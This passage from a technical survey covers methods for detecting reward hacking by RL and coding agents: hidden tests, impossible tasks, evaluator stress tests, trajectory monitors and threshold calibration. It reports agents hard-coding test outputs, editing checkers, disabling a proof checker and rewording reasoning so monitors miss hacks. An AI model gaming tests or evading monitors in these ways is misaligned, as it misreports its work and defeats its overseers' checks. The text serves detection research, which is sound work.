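| 5% to 8% | 601 | 1,354 |
| 5% to 6% | about 5,000 | about 10,400 |

A held-out comparison can detect a large change with little effort, but a small one may be impractical to detect if people have to check each program.

The normal approximation also slightly overstates how well the test performs here. With 125 programs, an alarm at 12 failures has a false-positive rate of 2.3%. Raising the threshold to 13 failures lowers the rate to 1.0%, but the test then detects the rise only 75% of the time.

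The sample counts only programs that pass the visible tests. If the agent passes them on 80% of tasks, it has to attempt about 157 tasks. These should all be different, since 25 attempts at each of five tasks provide much less information than one attempt at each of 125 tasks. An engineer who repeats the test every week takes the 1% risk each time. Sequential tests address this problem.

### Hidden tests for coding agents

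Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine the same features in ways that the written specification already requires, so a program that meets the specification should pass both sets. The gap is

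$$\Delta=s_{\text{visible}}-s_{\text{hidden}},$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed.

Nearly every agent came close to a perfect visible score. Claude Code's hidden scores were 43 to 48 points lower than its visible scores, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although the fit was loose ($R^2 = 0.21$).

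The most blatant hack came from a Codex agent whose task was to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the attempts selected by visible score, so it chose the table.

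Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One SQL database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that its joining code had created. The user still gets a broken database, but calling this reward hacking is a loose use of the term, because the agent may just have written bad software.

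More thorough visible tests don't reliably close the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the database gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the compiler gap grew by 25 points.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) state in *Countdown-Code* that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not enough to establish hacking. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, they gave a language model each solution and both sets of tests. The model flagged a solution only if the code copied values from the visible tests or returned hard-coded answers. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with human labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).

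Khalifa and colleagues used this check to see whether hacking spreads from one task to another. They had trained the models on an arithmetic puzzle whose true reward is exact and easy to compute, but kept that reward out of training. The models could edit the file that checked their answers. When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 worked solutions, 1.2% of which were hacks, before reinforcement learning. Afterward, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacked in over 96% of the final evaluation. On HumanEval, the check flagged 38% of its visible passes, up from 3%.

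*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built from programming puzzles, combines hidden tests with language-model judges, a check for edited test files and human review. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, the judges detected reward hacking better than the hidden tests did. This is plausible, because a judge can read the code and find a table of memorised answers. Hidden tests are still the better way to measure how far the visible score overstates the program's quality. It seems best to use them to measure the failure rate, then have somebody read a sample of the failures to find the cause.

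### Impossible tasks

Another way to separate cheating from ordinary bugs is to give the agent tasks that it can't pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer, and in the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers to the same input. The agent has instructions to follow the specification, so any pass is cheating.

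GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks from SWE-bench, which consists of real bugs in large software projects. It cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained puzzles.

Some altered tasks can still be solved. Zhong and colleagues ran the original solution and an empty one against each altered SWE-bench task, and discarded the 8.8% of one-off changes where either solution passed. They didn't do this for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

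In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran the LiveCodeBench version on newer models in November 2026. Each agent worked in an isolated container, and the original, correct tests ran later on a copy that the agent couldn't reach.

| Model | One-off | Conflicting | Overall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 21.7% (16.3–28.2%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 2.8% (1.2–6.3%) |
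| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 1.7% (0.5–5.9%) |

In every case, the agent wrote code that treated the wrong test's input as a special case. Such code can't pass two contradictory tests, which explains the 0% rates. Sonnet's overall rate of 21.7% is therefore an average of 43% and 0%, and would change with the mix of tasks.

Impossible tasks measure how readily an agent cheats when honest work is bound to fail, so they are weak evidence of how often it cheats on ordinary tasks. Cheating rates also depend heavily on the instructions. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under looser wording and 1% of the time when told to stop and report flawed tests. Under the loosest wording, the agent is told both to write a correct implementation and to pass every test, so an agent that cheats is arguably following one of its two instructions. Engineers comparing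 model versions on these tasks should keep the wording, the tools and the number of permitted attempts fixed.

### Shared flaws and late results

A held-out measure can have the same flaw as the proxy. If one person misreads the specification and then writes both sets of tests, a wrong program can pass them all. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in the game Riverraid for surviving without shooting, and some agents used a bug to hold the plane still at the start of the level while the simulator kept running. Held-out survival time would not have revealed the problem, because the stationary plane survives, but the game score would have, because the plane earns points by passing checkpoints.

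People may also disagree about what the true reward is. In another of Pan and colleagues' simulations, larger networks lowered a diabetic patient's health risk but used more insulin, which made the treatment more expensive. A held-out measure of cost would show a gap between the proxy and the true reward, but a measure of health would not.

Late results cause a subtler error. Suppose 19 cars finish their journeys in ten minutes and the twentieth waits on the ramp indefinitely. If the engineer averages only completed journeys, the average commute is ten minutes and the waiting car goes unnoticed. Including the time unfinished journeys have taken so far fixes this. For a coding agent, the best evidence may be bugs that users report weeks later, when the agent may already have written thousands more programs.

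If the mix of tasks shifts toward harder ones, the gap between the proxy reward and the held-out measures can widen even if the agent behaves exactly as before. Comparing tasks matched for difficulty removes this problem, and can also expose an agent that quietly does worse work on one subject.

### Stress-testing the evaluator

When held-out results are scarce, engineers can check whether a high proxy score survives changes that shouldn't affect it. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, do this for language models whose answers are scored by another model, the judge. They make five versions of an answer that change only its format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points. They make five more that keep the format but paraphrase or condense the content. If $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$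 are the average falls in the judge's score, the test computes

$$G=\frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}+\Delta_{\text{cnt}}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and flags the answer if $G$ exceeds 0.6. Suppose an answer scores 8.0, its reformatted versions average 6.8 and its reworded versions average 7.7. Then $G$ is $1.2/1.5=0.8$, which suggests that the answer owed its score mainly to its format.

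The formula has two problems. If the judge gives a paraphrase about the same score, as it should, $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ is close to zero, and even a slight preference for the original format pushes $G$ towards 1. If rewording raises the score, $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ is negative and $G$ can exceed 1. In one of the paper's examples, the two falls are 0.31 and −0.12, which makes $G$ about 1.6, although the paper gives its range as 0 to 1.

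Reinforcement-learning agents can be tested by changing physics settings, boundary conditions or sensor noise. If an agent's high reward vanishes after a slight change in the physics, the agent may have been exploiting a bug in the simulator, or it may just be fragile.

Akter and colleagues report these results, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is another name for the true-positive rate:

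| | Reinforcement learning | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled cases | 2,156 episodes | 1,200 |
| Precision | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| Recall | 81.7% | 78.6% |

The language-model figures may be a little high. They are the same as the paper's figures for summaries judged by GPT-4, one of its better-scoring combinations. An appendix gives 71.7% and 75.2% for all 1,200 cases.

The reinforcement-learning figures are hardly evidence for stress testing, because they come from six detectors that, as the appendix describes them, don't perturb anything. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same precision and recall for those detectors on the same number of labelled episodes.

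These results do support using a held-out measure. Two of the six detectors compare the proxy reward with the true objective, one by their ratio and the other by their correlation. A panel of five experts had defined the true objective for each environment. Removing either detector lowers the F1 score from 0.800 to about 0.76, whereas removing any of the other four lowers it by at most 0.013. An autoencoder trained only on normal trajectories scored 0.696.

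The stress test does improve detection for language models, since removing it from a group of three detectors lowered F1 from 0.734 to 0.694. It caught 76% of format exploits but only 12% to 18% of confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations, because reformatting a false statement doesn't change how convincing it looks to the judge. Tracking the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings caught 48% of format exploits and 67% to 71% of the other three.

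Akter and colleagues say that correlation tracking and the method of combining detectors transfer directly between reinforcement learning and language models, while the perturbations and the checks on them need to be redesigned. Correlation tracking had an AUROC of 0.821 in reinforcement learning and 0.798 for language models, but its threshold didn't transfer. The reinforcement-learning version raises an alarm when the correlation falls by 0.5. In one language-model experiment, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, too little to trigger that alarm. A threshold based on normal variation triggered an alarm at the fourth checkpoint, after a drop of 0.15.

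Across the experiments, alarms came a median of three checkpoints before people noticed the decline in quality. The paper says this monitoring needs human labels only for calibration and occasional audits, but calculating a correlation with human ratings requires continuing to collect them.

### Predicting when hacking will take over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict reward hacking before a training run begins. They define its onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled episodes are hacks. In their main experiment, language models solve programming problems. The prompt names the function that will evaluate the solution, run_tests, but doesn't show it, so a model can write its own version that accepts anything. The researchers label each attempt as correct, a hack or other, using held-out tests and checks on any run_tests function the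 model wrote.

SimHack simulates how these labels change during training. For every problem it stores the probabilities of the three outcomes. At each step it draws a batch of attempts from those probabilities and then updates them, roughly according to

$$S_{t+1}\propto\alpha(B_t)\odot S_t+\beta(B_t).$$

$S_t$ holds the probabilities for all problems, and $B_t$ holds the outcomes in the batch. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and $\beta$ adds new ones. Through either one, a successful hack on one problem can make hacks on other problems more likely.

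Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes, which differed in the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. When they used five real runs of each recipe to predict five others, the error was 23.5%, because onset varies so much from run to run.

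For one recipe, both methods had an error of exactly zero. Runs that never reach the halfway mark are counted as reaching it at the final step, so probably neither the real nor the simulated runs reached it. Without this recipe, the average error is 12.9%.

The predictions were accurate enough to be useful. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orderings of the problems. In real training, these delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings. An engineer could also use a predicted onset to decide when to run a resource-intensive held-out measure more often.

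SimHack can only predict hacks that the labelling method detects. It also needs earlier runs from the same environment with the same pool of problems, so it has nothing to learn from if a loophole is new or no earlier run exploited it. The 11.3% applies to one loophole and one pair of small models. It doesn't include a second loophole that Deng and colleagues simulated, in which models hard-code the answers to visible examples. The simulator doesn't reproduce the exact course of a run. An onset defined at 50% is also late for many purposes, since a model that hacks in 40% of its episodes hasn't reached it.

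## Detecting anomalies in the tool calls of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tool calls. It writes text, such as a shell command, a request to a web service or a message to a user, and the software around it carries out the request and returns the result. An agent driving a simulated car only has to choose an acceleration, but a command can be almost any string of characters, so a new run will usually contain many commands that never appear in the reference runs, even if nothing is wrong.

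### Different commands, same action

An agent can read a file with `cat`, with `head` or with a line of Python. Suppose a reference policy reads a particular file on half of its steps, using 50 different commands equally often. Reading the file has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, but each command has a probability of 0.01 and a surprisal of 4.6 nats. Subtracting the policy's entropy corrects for the extra surprisal on average, but the choice of command still adds noise. An agent that does the same things as the reference policy but phrases its commands differently will look anomalous.

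The same command can also have different effects or serve different purposes. `python solve.py` runs whatever code the file contains, and reading a test file may be ordinary debugging in one task and a way to copy the answers in another.

One remedy is to log each command's effects instead of its wording. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) breaks shell commands down into the files they touch and the network addresses they contact. If its parser can't interpret part of a command, the system won't certify the run as clean.

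More often, researchers give the transcript to a language-model judge, which can recognise the same action when it is worded differently. A judge can also read the agent's written reasoning, which raises the question of how much it could detect from the actions alone.

### Actions with and without the reasoning

Bercovich and colleagues tested this on Terminal Wrench, their dataset of command-line runs. They took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks, told agents to look for ways to pass the tests without doing the task, and confirmed that 331 were hackable. In 2,243 of the 3,632 hacks, the agent's solution passed the tests but contained no real logic. In 529, the agent read the checker's source code or an answer key, and in 428, it replaced or altered system software.

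The judge, GPT-5.4, rated each run's suspiciousness from 0 to 1. It read one version of the hacks with the agent's reasoning, reworded to remove references to hacking, and another with all of the agent's commentary blanked out. Belenky and colleagues trained a much smaller detector, a network with 14 million parameters, on the same dataset. These are the shares of hacks that each detector caught at a false-positive rate of 5%:

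| | Language-model judge | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visible | 62% | 83% |
| Reasoning removed for the test only | 44% | 9% |
| Reasoning removed for training and the test | – | 23% |

The small network turns each run $\tau$ into a list of 128 numbers, $f(\tau)$. For every pair of runs, training reduces

$$\left(\lVert f(\tau_i)-f(\tau_j)\rVert_2-\tfrac{2}{3}\lVert R_i-R_j\rVert_1\right)^2,$$

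where $R$ holds three yes-or-no labels: whether the run earned a reward, whether it was a hack, and whether the agent had instructions to hack. Two runs that differ on two labels should therefore end up 4/3 apart. A linear probe, here a logistic regression on the 128 numbers, then estimates the probability of a hack. Belenky and colleagues estimate, without having measured it, that this costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much per run as the judge.

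A random score would catch 5% of hacks at this threshold, so the network that caught 9% had learned to rely almost entirely on the reasoning. The version trained without reasoning did better, so the actions contain some evidence. It responded most to commands that looked for the checker or searched files for secrets, which helps explain why the hacks it missed looked like ordinary file exploration. It added little to the network trained with reasoning. Of 167 hacks in a test subset, that network caught 143 and the version without reasoning caught 74, only 7 of which the other had missed. The version without reasoning also raised 43 false alarms that the other did not raise.

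The judge's 44% suggests that the actions contain more evidence than the small network found. But a judge without access to any reasoning would get a somewhat different figure. The honest runs have the same average score, 0.178, in every version of the test, so apparently only the hacks had their reasoning removed. Honest runs might also look more suspicious without theirs. The effect of removing reasoning also varied by agent. Without it, the judge's AUROC was 0.95 for hacks by GPT-5.4 but 0.88 for those by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

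Including reasoning in the transcripts doesn't help every judge. When Quan and colleagues removed it from the transcripts in their benchmark, AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.950 for Qwen 3.5 Flash, stayed at 0.816 for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 0.779 to 0.849 for the weaker Qwen3.5-4B. All three did much worse when given only the reasoning, with AUROCs of 0.588 to 0.655, perhaps partly because some transcripts contain little of it.

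An agent's reasoning can also contradict its behaviour. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models that learned from a flawed reward to write up to three times the permitted number of words, while their reasoning was mainly about staying within the limit. A stronger monitor helped only slightly, because the reasoning contained little evidence of the hack. Rewording the reasoning can also hide a hack. Belenky and colleagues had a language model rewrite the reasoning in 30 detected hacks in neutral technical language, without changing the commands, and their network then missed 7 of them. Reasoning is good evidence when it is candid, but training against a monitor can make it less candid.

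### When the transcript gives away the label

Label leakage occurs when a dataset contains clues to the right answer that wouldn't exist in real use. In Terminal Wrench, every hack came from an agent told to hack, and every honest run in the judge's test came from an agent not told to. On the original transcripts, a simple classifier that counted words in the first two actions had an AUROC of about 0.97, as high as the judge's.

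The rewording was meant to remove mentions of the assignment from the transcripts, but Belenky and colleagues found that 1,246 of the 3,632 reworded transcripts (34%) still mentioned it, for example by calling the agent an authorised red-team tester. They dropped these runs before training their network, but the judge's 62% comes from the full set.

Even the judge's 71% on the cleaned test data isn't directly comparable with the network's 83%. The network's test included 248 runs in which an agent had instructions to hack but didn't earn a reward by hacking. The judge's test excluded these runs because the judge gave them high suspicion scores, with a median of 0.94. Belenky and colleagues say the agents refused to hack in these runs, but many of the runs earned no reward at all, so some may be failed hacks, for which high suspicion scores would be correct.

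On the same 442 runs as the judge, the network caught 91% of the hacks. This is an easier test for the network, because it was trained to separate agents with instructions to hack from agents without them, and in these runs the agents that hacked were exactly those with the instructions. Still, the network must detect more than the instructions. Its AUROC was 0.965 on the 442 runs and 0.947 on all 690, which implies about 0.93 for telling hacks apart from the 248 other runs whose agents had the same instructions.

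### What the transcript leaves out

Zheng and colleagues got a much worse result from transcripts. They gave a language model the task, the agent's transcript and the final outcome, and asked whether the agent had hacked the reward. The model was right only 36% of the time. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the clean runs. The paper reports a sample of 40 trajectories, but the two rates only give whole numbers of runs if there were 40 of each kind, with 26 hacks missed and 25 clean runs flagged.

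Random guessing would be right half the time and would do this badly only about once in 100 tries. Both error rates are high, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the result. The clean runs in this sample must have tended to look more suspicious than the hacks.

BenchShield adds records from the system that runs and grades the agent. They show which protected files the agent could reach or change, what the grader took as input, and where the reported score came from. In one task, an agent had to prove a theorem in the proof language Lean. It tried to edit a stored build, gave up, and then submitted a file that switched off part of the proof checker. The transcript includes both attempts, and the record of the grader's input shows that only the second affected the score.

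With these records, BenchShield classified 126 of 144 runs, 121 of them correctly (96%). If the 18 unclassified runs count as errors, its accuracy is 84%. The 121 correct classifications include 34 runs of the benchmarks' own reference solutions, which should be easy to recognise as clean.

The extra records probably don't account for the whole improvement over 36%. The two tests used different samples, and BenchShield also uses several language-model auditors, each of which answers a narrow question about one part of the evidence. In one case, an agent had to write a program to make a simulated robot walk. When the grader ran it, the agent's program rewrote the robot's specifications to make the robot almost weightless, so that nearly any movement would pass. The records of the agent's actions showed no violation. An auditor identified the hack from the submitted program and its edit history,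 both taken from the transcript.

The good results on Terminal Wrench and the bad one on the BenchShield data can both be right, because the second test is harder. Terminal Wrench compares successful hacks by agents told to hack with honest successes by agents that weren't. The BenchShield data includes unprompted hacks, failed attempts, and honest runs on tasks with the same loopholes. Its hacks also begin later, with the median first attempt 60% of the way through the run, after legitimate work. On Terminal Wrench, more than half of the evidence used by Belenky and colleagues' network was in the first fifth of the run, perhaps because agents told to hack began by inspecting the checker.

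Quan and colleagues also found that judges do worse on long runs with many tool calls. The four strongest judges with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of such runs than on the other four. The two groups of datasets also differ in other ways, including the types of hack.

### Hacks and honest failures

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task to separate cheating from honest failure, since both can leave a gap between an agent's score and its real progress. The agent must match customer orders to delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can raise the score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without evidence. To label each run, Kezendirane replayed it, undid any manipulation and checked whether the score fell.

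In 60 runs by a small agent, there were 14 attempts to manipulate the score and 35 honest failures. The table shows how many of each three monitors flagged:

| Monitor | Attempts caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, second prompt | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

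Changing the small monitor's prompt reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Gemini separated the two groups better, with an AUROC of 0.80, but the 95% interval is wide (0.66 to 0.93) because there were so few attempts.

These monitors received the full log plus a summary of how each action had changed the orders. The summary came close to stating the answer, but with the first prompt it raised the small monitor's false alarms on honest failures from 10 to 20 and the attempts it caught only from 10 to 13. Gemini caught fewer attempts with the summary than without it. The fixed rules performed almost perfectly with the same kind of information, so extra records are most useful when somebody knows exactly what to check.

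Fixed rules can't catch a trick that nobody has thought of. Kezendirane tested a trick the rules didn't cover, in which the agent raises the share of orders completed by adding irrelevant orders to its list and completing them. Gemini usually described the action correctly but flagged none of the 30 examples, even though its prompt defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress. With the log alone, Llama flagged all 25 examples in the second round and none of 25 honest runs that looked similar. But its explanations described things that hadn't happened, and with the summary it also flagged 15 of the honest runs.

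### Judging runs in groups

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested whether judges detect reward hacks better when they can compare runs. Their dataset, TRACE, contains 517 coding conversations. Of these, 268 contain hacks, which fall into 54 types, and 249 are clean. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, including simulated tool calls, and three software engineers checked them.

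GPT-5.2 was the best judge of single conversations, with a "detection rate" of 45%, and it reached 63% when it read conversations in groups. This "detection rate" is the macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for hacked and clean conversations, not the share of hacks caught. Guessing at random would score about 50% and calling everything clean about 33%, so even the best judge scored below chance on single conversations. Excessive caution about flagging hacks explains at least some of the low scores. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single conversations but missed most of the hacks, and its score rose by 34 points when it read conversations in groups of ten.

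The judges often excused a hack because the user had accepted the result or because the agent had been open about taking a shortcut. They were better at identifying test tampering than at identifying hacks that could be recognized only by understanding the wider context, such as misuse of leaked information.

The judges were better at identifying the type of hack when 90% of the group was clean than when 25% was. Group judging therefore suits a system where hacks are rare. Like any comparison with peers, it would be less useful if most of the agents had found the same loophole.

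### Reading the steps in order

A cheaper approach is to turn each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and apply a conventional novelty detector. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, first averaged the embeddings $e_i$ of all $n$ steps,

$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i,$$

and looked for unusual averages. In a ten-step run, replacing one step moves the average by only a tenth of the distance between the old step and the new one. The normal variation between tasks can easily hide such a small shift. The average also stays the same if the steps change order, so deleting a file before backing it up looks the same as backing it up first.

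The three detectors that used these averages had F1 scores of 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69. Flagging every run in the test would score about 0.63, which is better than two of the three.

Trajectory Guard keeps the order. It is an autoencoder that reads the steps one at a time and compresses the whole run into 128 numbers. Another network turns the task description into 128 numbers as well. Training minimises

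$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{contrastive}}+0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{reconstruction}}.$$

The first term brings each task close to its own run and pushes it away from runs for other tasks, which helps detect a plan that doesn't fit the task. The second penalises errors in reconstructing the steps, which helps detect a sequence that is itself odd. Together they gave an F1 score of 0.92 on a validation set, compared with 0.82 for the first term alone and 0.75 for the second. F1 was also 0.92 on the synthetic test set. The model takes 32 milliseconds per run, while the language-model judges that Advani tested take more than half a second. Its F1 score falls from 0.96 on runs of 2 to 5 steps to 0.87 on runs of 11 or more, because it has to fit every run into 128 numbers, whatever its length.

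The anomalies were fairly crude. GPT-5 inserted one to three inappropriate steps into normal runs, such as a search for new apps in the middle of changing a phone plan. The extra steps also made the runs longer, which could have made them easier to detect. The detection model caught 92% and 86% of the anomalies in two outside datasets of real failures and attacks, but neither test included normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

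In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also try to find the step where a run goes wrong, so that the agent can return to that point instead of starting again. They took normal runs, introduced an error at a chosen step, and had a language model write the rest of the run. The three kinds of error were failing at the task, wasting steps, and carrying on when the task was finished or impossible. This produced 31,742 anomalous runs, each paired with its original. Because they had chosen where to put each error, they did not have to label its location by hand.

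After fine-tuning on this data, a model with 4 billion parameters had a macro F1 score of 81.8%, up from 70.4%. It found the exact step and gave a roughly matching description of the error 53.8% of the time, up from 5.5%. A version trained without tasks set in simulated physical environments still reached 83.1% on those tasks, but located the error in only 38.3% of cases, compared with 52.5% for the version trained on them. The way the data was made could leak the label here too. If the model that finished the anomalous runs writes differently from the agents that produced the normal ones, the style will change at the error.

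### What the detectors learned from

Of these methods, only the simple detectors that Advani tried first rely purely on novelty. TrajAD was trained on labelled synthetic errors, and Belenky and colleagues' network on labelled hacks. Trajectory Guard is closer to a novelty detector because it was trained only on normal runs, but Advani used synthetic anomalies to choose its threshold. The judges had no special training for these tests, but they already had general knowledge of cheating and, in most cases, a prompt describing what to look for.

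Training on labelled examples can make a detector much better at finding similar hacks but worse at finding others. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model six times, each time leaving out one of six datasets and testing on it. AUROC rose on five, in one case from 0.745 to 0.984. On the sixth, a collection of short tasks with openly exploitable scoring rules, it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. Anyone who trains a detector on known hacks should therefore hold out at least one kind and check whether the detector still finds it.

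## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

Researchers can choose a detector's threshold after seeing how it scores a test set of labelled hacks, but an engineer has to set the threshold before turning the detector on, usually using only clean episodes, and then accept the false alarms that result.

### Ranking a new episode among clean ones

To calibrate the threshold, the engineer scores $n$ clean episodes that played no part in fitting the detector. Each new episode then gets a p-value from its rank among them:

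$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\,s_i\ge s_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}.$$

Here $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the clean scores, and # counts those at least as high as the new score. If there are 99 clean episodes and two of them score at least as high as the new episode, $p$ is 3/100, or 0.03. An engineer who can accept alarms on 5% of normal episodes would raise one whenever $p$ is at most 0.05. With 99 clean episodes, that happens when the new episode scores higher than the fifth-highest clean one.

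Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) explain why this works in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. If the new episode is normal, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five. Ties can only make false alarms rarer. The argument doesn't depend on how the detector works or how its scores are distributed, so the method avoids the error in the three-action surprisal example, where a threshold based on the normal curve caused twice as many false alarms as intended.

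The 1 in the numerator counts the new episode, so $p$ can never be zero. With 99 clean episodes, even the most extreme score gives a $p$ of 0.01. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per episode therefore needs at least 999 clean episodes, and with exactly 999 the alarm goes off only when a new episode scores higher than all of them. *ENCP* (2026), a method for robots that navigate by following written directions, sets its threshold to infinity when there are too few calibration episodes for the target, and a detector with that threshold would never raise an alarm.

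The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. Bates and colleagues show that the actual false-positive rate varies from set to set, following a Beta$(\ell,\,n+1-\ell)$ distribution, where $n$ is the number of clean episodes in the set, $\alpha$ is the target rate, and $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. With 999 clean episodes and a target of 0.1%, there is a 14% chance that the actual rate is above 0.2% and a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%. To be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, the engineer needs 2,995 clean episodes, with the threshold at their highest score.

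Bates and colleagues also propose more conservative p-values, whose guarantee holds at every threshold at once with a chosen confidence level. With 1,000 clean episodes and 90% confidence, a $p$ of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The correction makes the detector miss more anomalies, but an engineer with only one calibration set may prefer it.

### When the clean episodes stop being representative

All of this assumes that new normal episodes are exchangeable with the clean ones, meaning that shuffling the two together would not change their joint probability. A new task, a new model version or a change in the environment can break that assumption.

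Suppose the clean scores follow a bell curve and the threshold cuts off the top 0.1%. If an update to the agent raises every normal score by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate becomes 0.48%, almost five times the target. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behavior among the causes of such shifts. It recommends recalibrating during long deployments.

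Setting a threshold for a new task is harder because there may be no clean episodes of it yet. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a failure detector on a robot's successful runs at familiar tasks, then uses the same threshold on unfamiliar ones. It acknowledges that exchangeability then holds only approximately, but argues that the threshold transfers because successful runs had similar scores on both sets of tasks. That is reasonable evidence for those tasks, but the threshold might not transfer to others. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) sets thresholds in the same way but does not assume that the guarantee holds.

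Steps within an episode are not exchangeable either, since each depends on the one before. A threshold at the top 0.1% can therefore be unreliable even when it is based on 10,000 step scores. If those scores came from 20 clean episodes of 500 steps, and one episode was unusual throughout, that episode's scores alone would determine the threshold.

### From steps to episodes

A detector that flags 0.1% of clean steps has 500 chances to raise a false alarm in a 500-step episode. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one is

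$$1-0.999^{500}=0.39.$$

So 39% of clean episodes would trigger an alarm. To bring that down to 1%, the engineer would have to flag only about one clean step in 50,000.

In practice, false alarms on correlated steps tend to come in runs. If each run lasts ten steps, flagging 0.1% of steps sets off an alarm in only about 5% of episodes. The per-step rate therefore doesn't determine the per-episode rate, and an engineer who wants to control the latter should calibrate it directly. The usual method is to give each clean episode a single score, its maximum over all steps,

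$$M=\max_{1\le t\le T} z_t,$$

and rank a new episode's maximum among these. An alarm goes off at some step exactly when the maximum crosses the threshold, so the correlation between steps no longer matters. The episodes still have to be exchangeable with one another.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses this approach to bound the probability of a false alarm at any point during a new successful run, up to a maximum run length. A longer episode has more chances to reach a high score, so an agent that starts taking twice as many steps will trigger more alarms even if each step is as normal as before. The clean episodes should therefore have the same mix of lengths as the new ones. If an agent runs continuously, the engineer can divide its activity into fixed periods, such as an hour, and treat each as an episode.

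In their comparison of fifteen detectors, Mittag and colleagues used 20 clean episodes per policy for calibration and set almost all the thresholds at the 95th percentile of the step scores. About 5% of clean steps then triggered an alarm, or 25 in an average 500-step episode. These thresholds allow detectors to be compared on equal terms, but they produce too many false alarms for practical use. Calibrating on the episode maximum wouldn't have helped much, because the lowest false-alarm rate that 20 episodes can guarantee is 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

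After setting the threshold, the engineer should check it on fresh clean episodes. If 300 episodes trigger no alarms, the false-alarm rate could still be about 1%, since a detector with that rate has a 5% chance of raising no alarms in 300 clean episodes. In general, no alarms in $n$ clean episodes gives a 95% upper limit of about $3/n$ on the false-alarm rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests fraud detection for agents that spend money, follows this rule. One of its detectors raised no false alarms on 80 legitimate pieces of reasoning, and the paper reports the rate as at most 3.8% instead of zero.

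### Scores with too few values

Some detectors give many clean episodes the same score, which limits the choice of threshold. Suppose a language-model judge rates suspicion from 0 to 10 and gives 3% of clean episodes a 10. Any threshold that flags anything then has a false-positive rate of at least 3%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that a monitor like this has no usable threshold if the engineer can tolerate only 1%.

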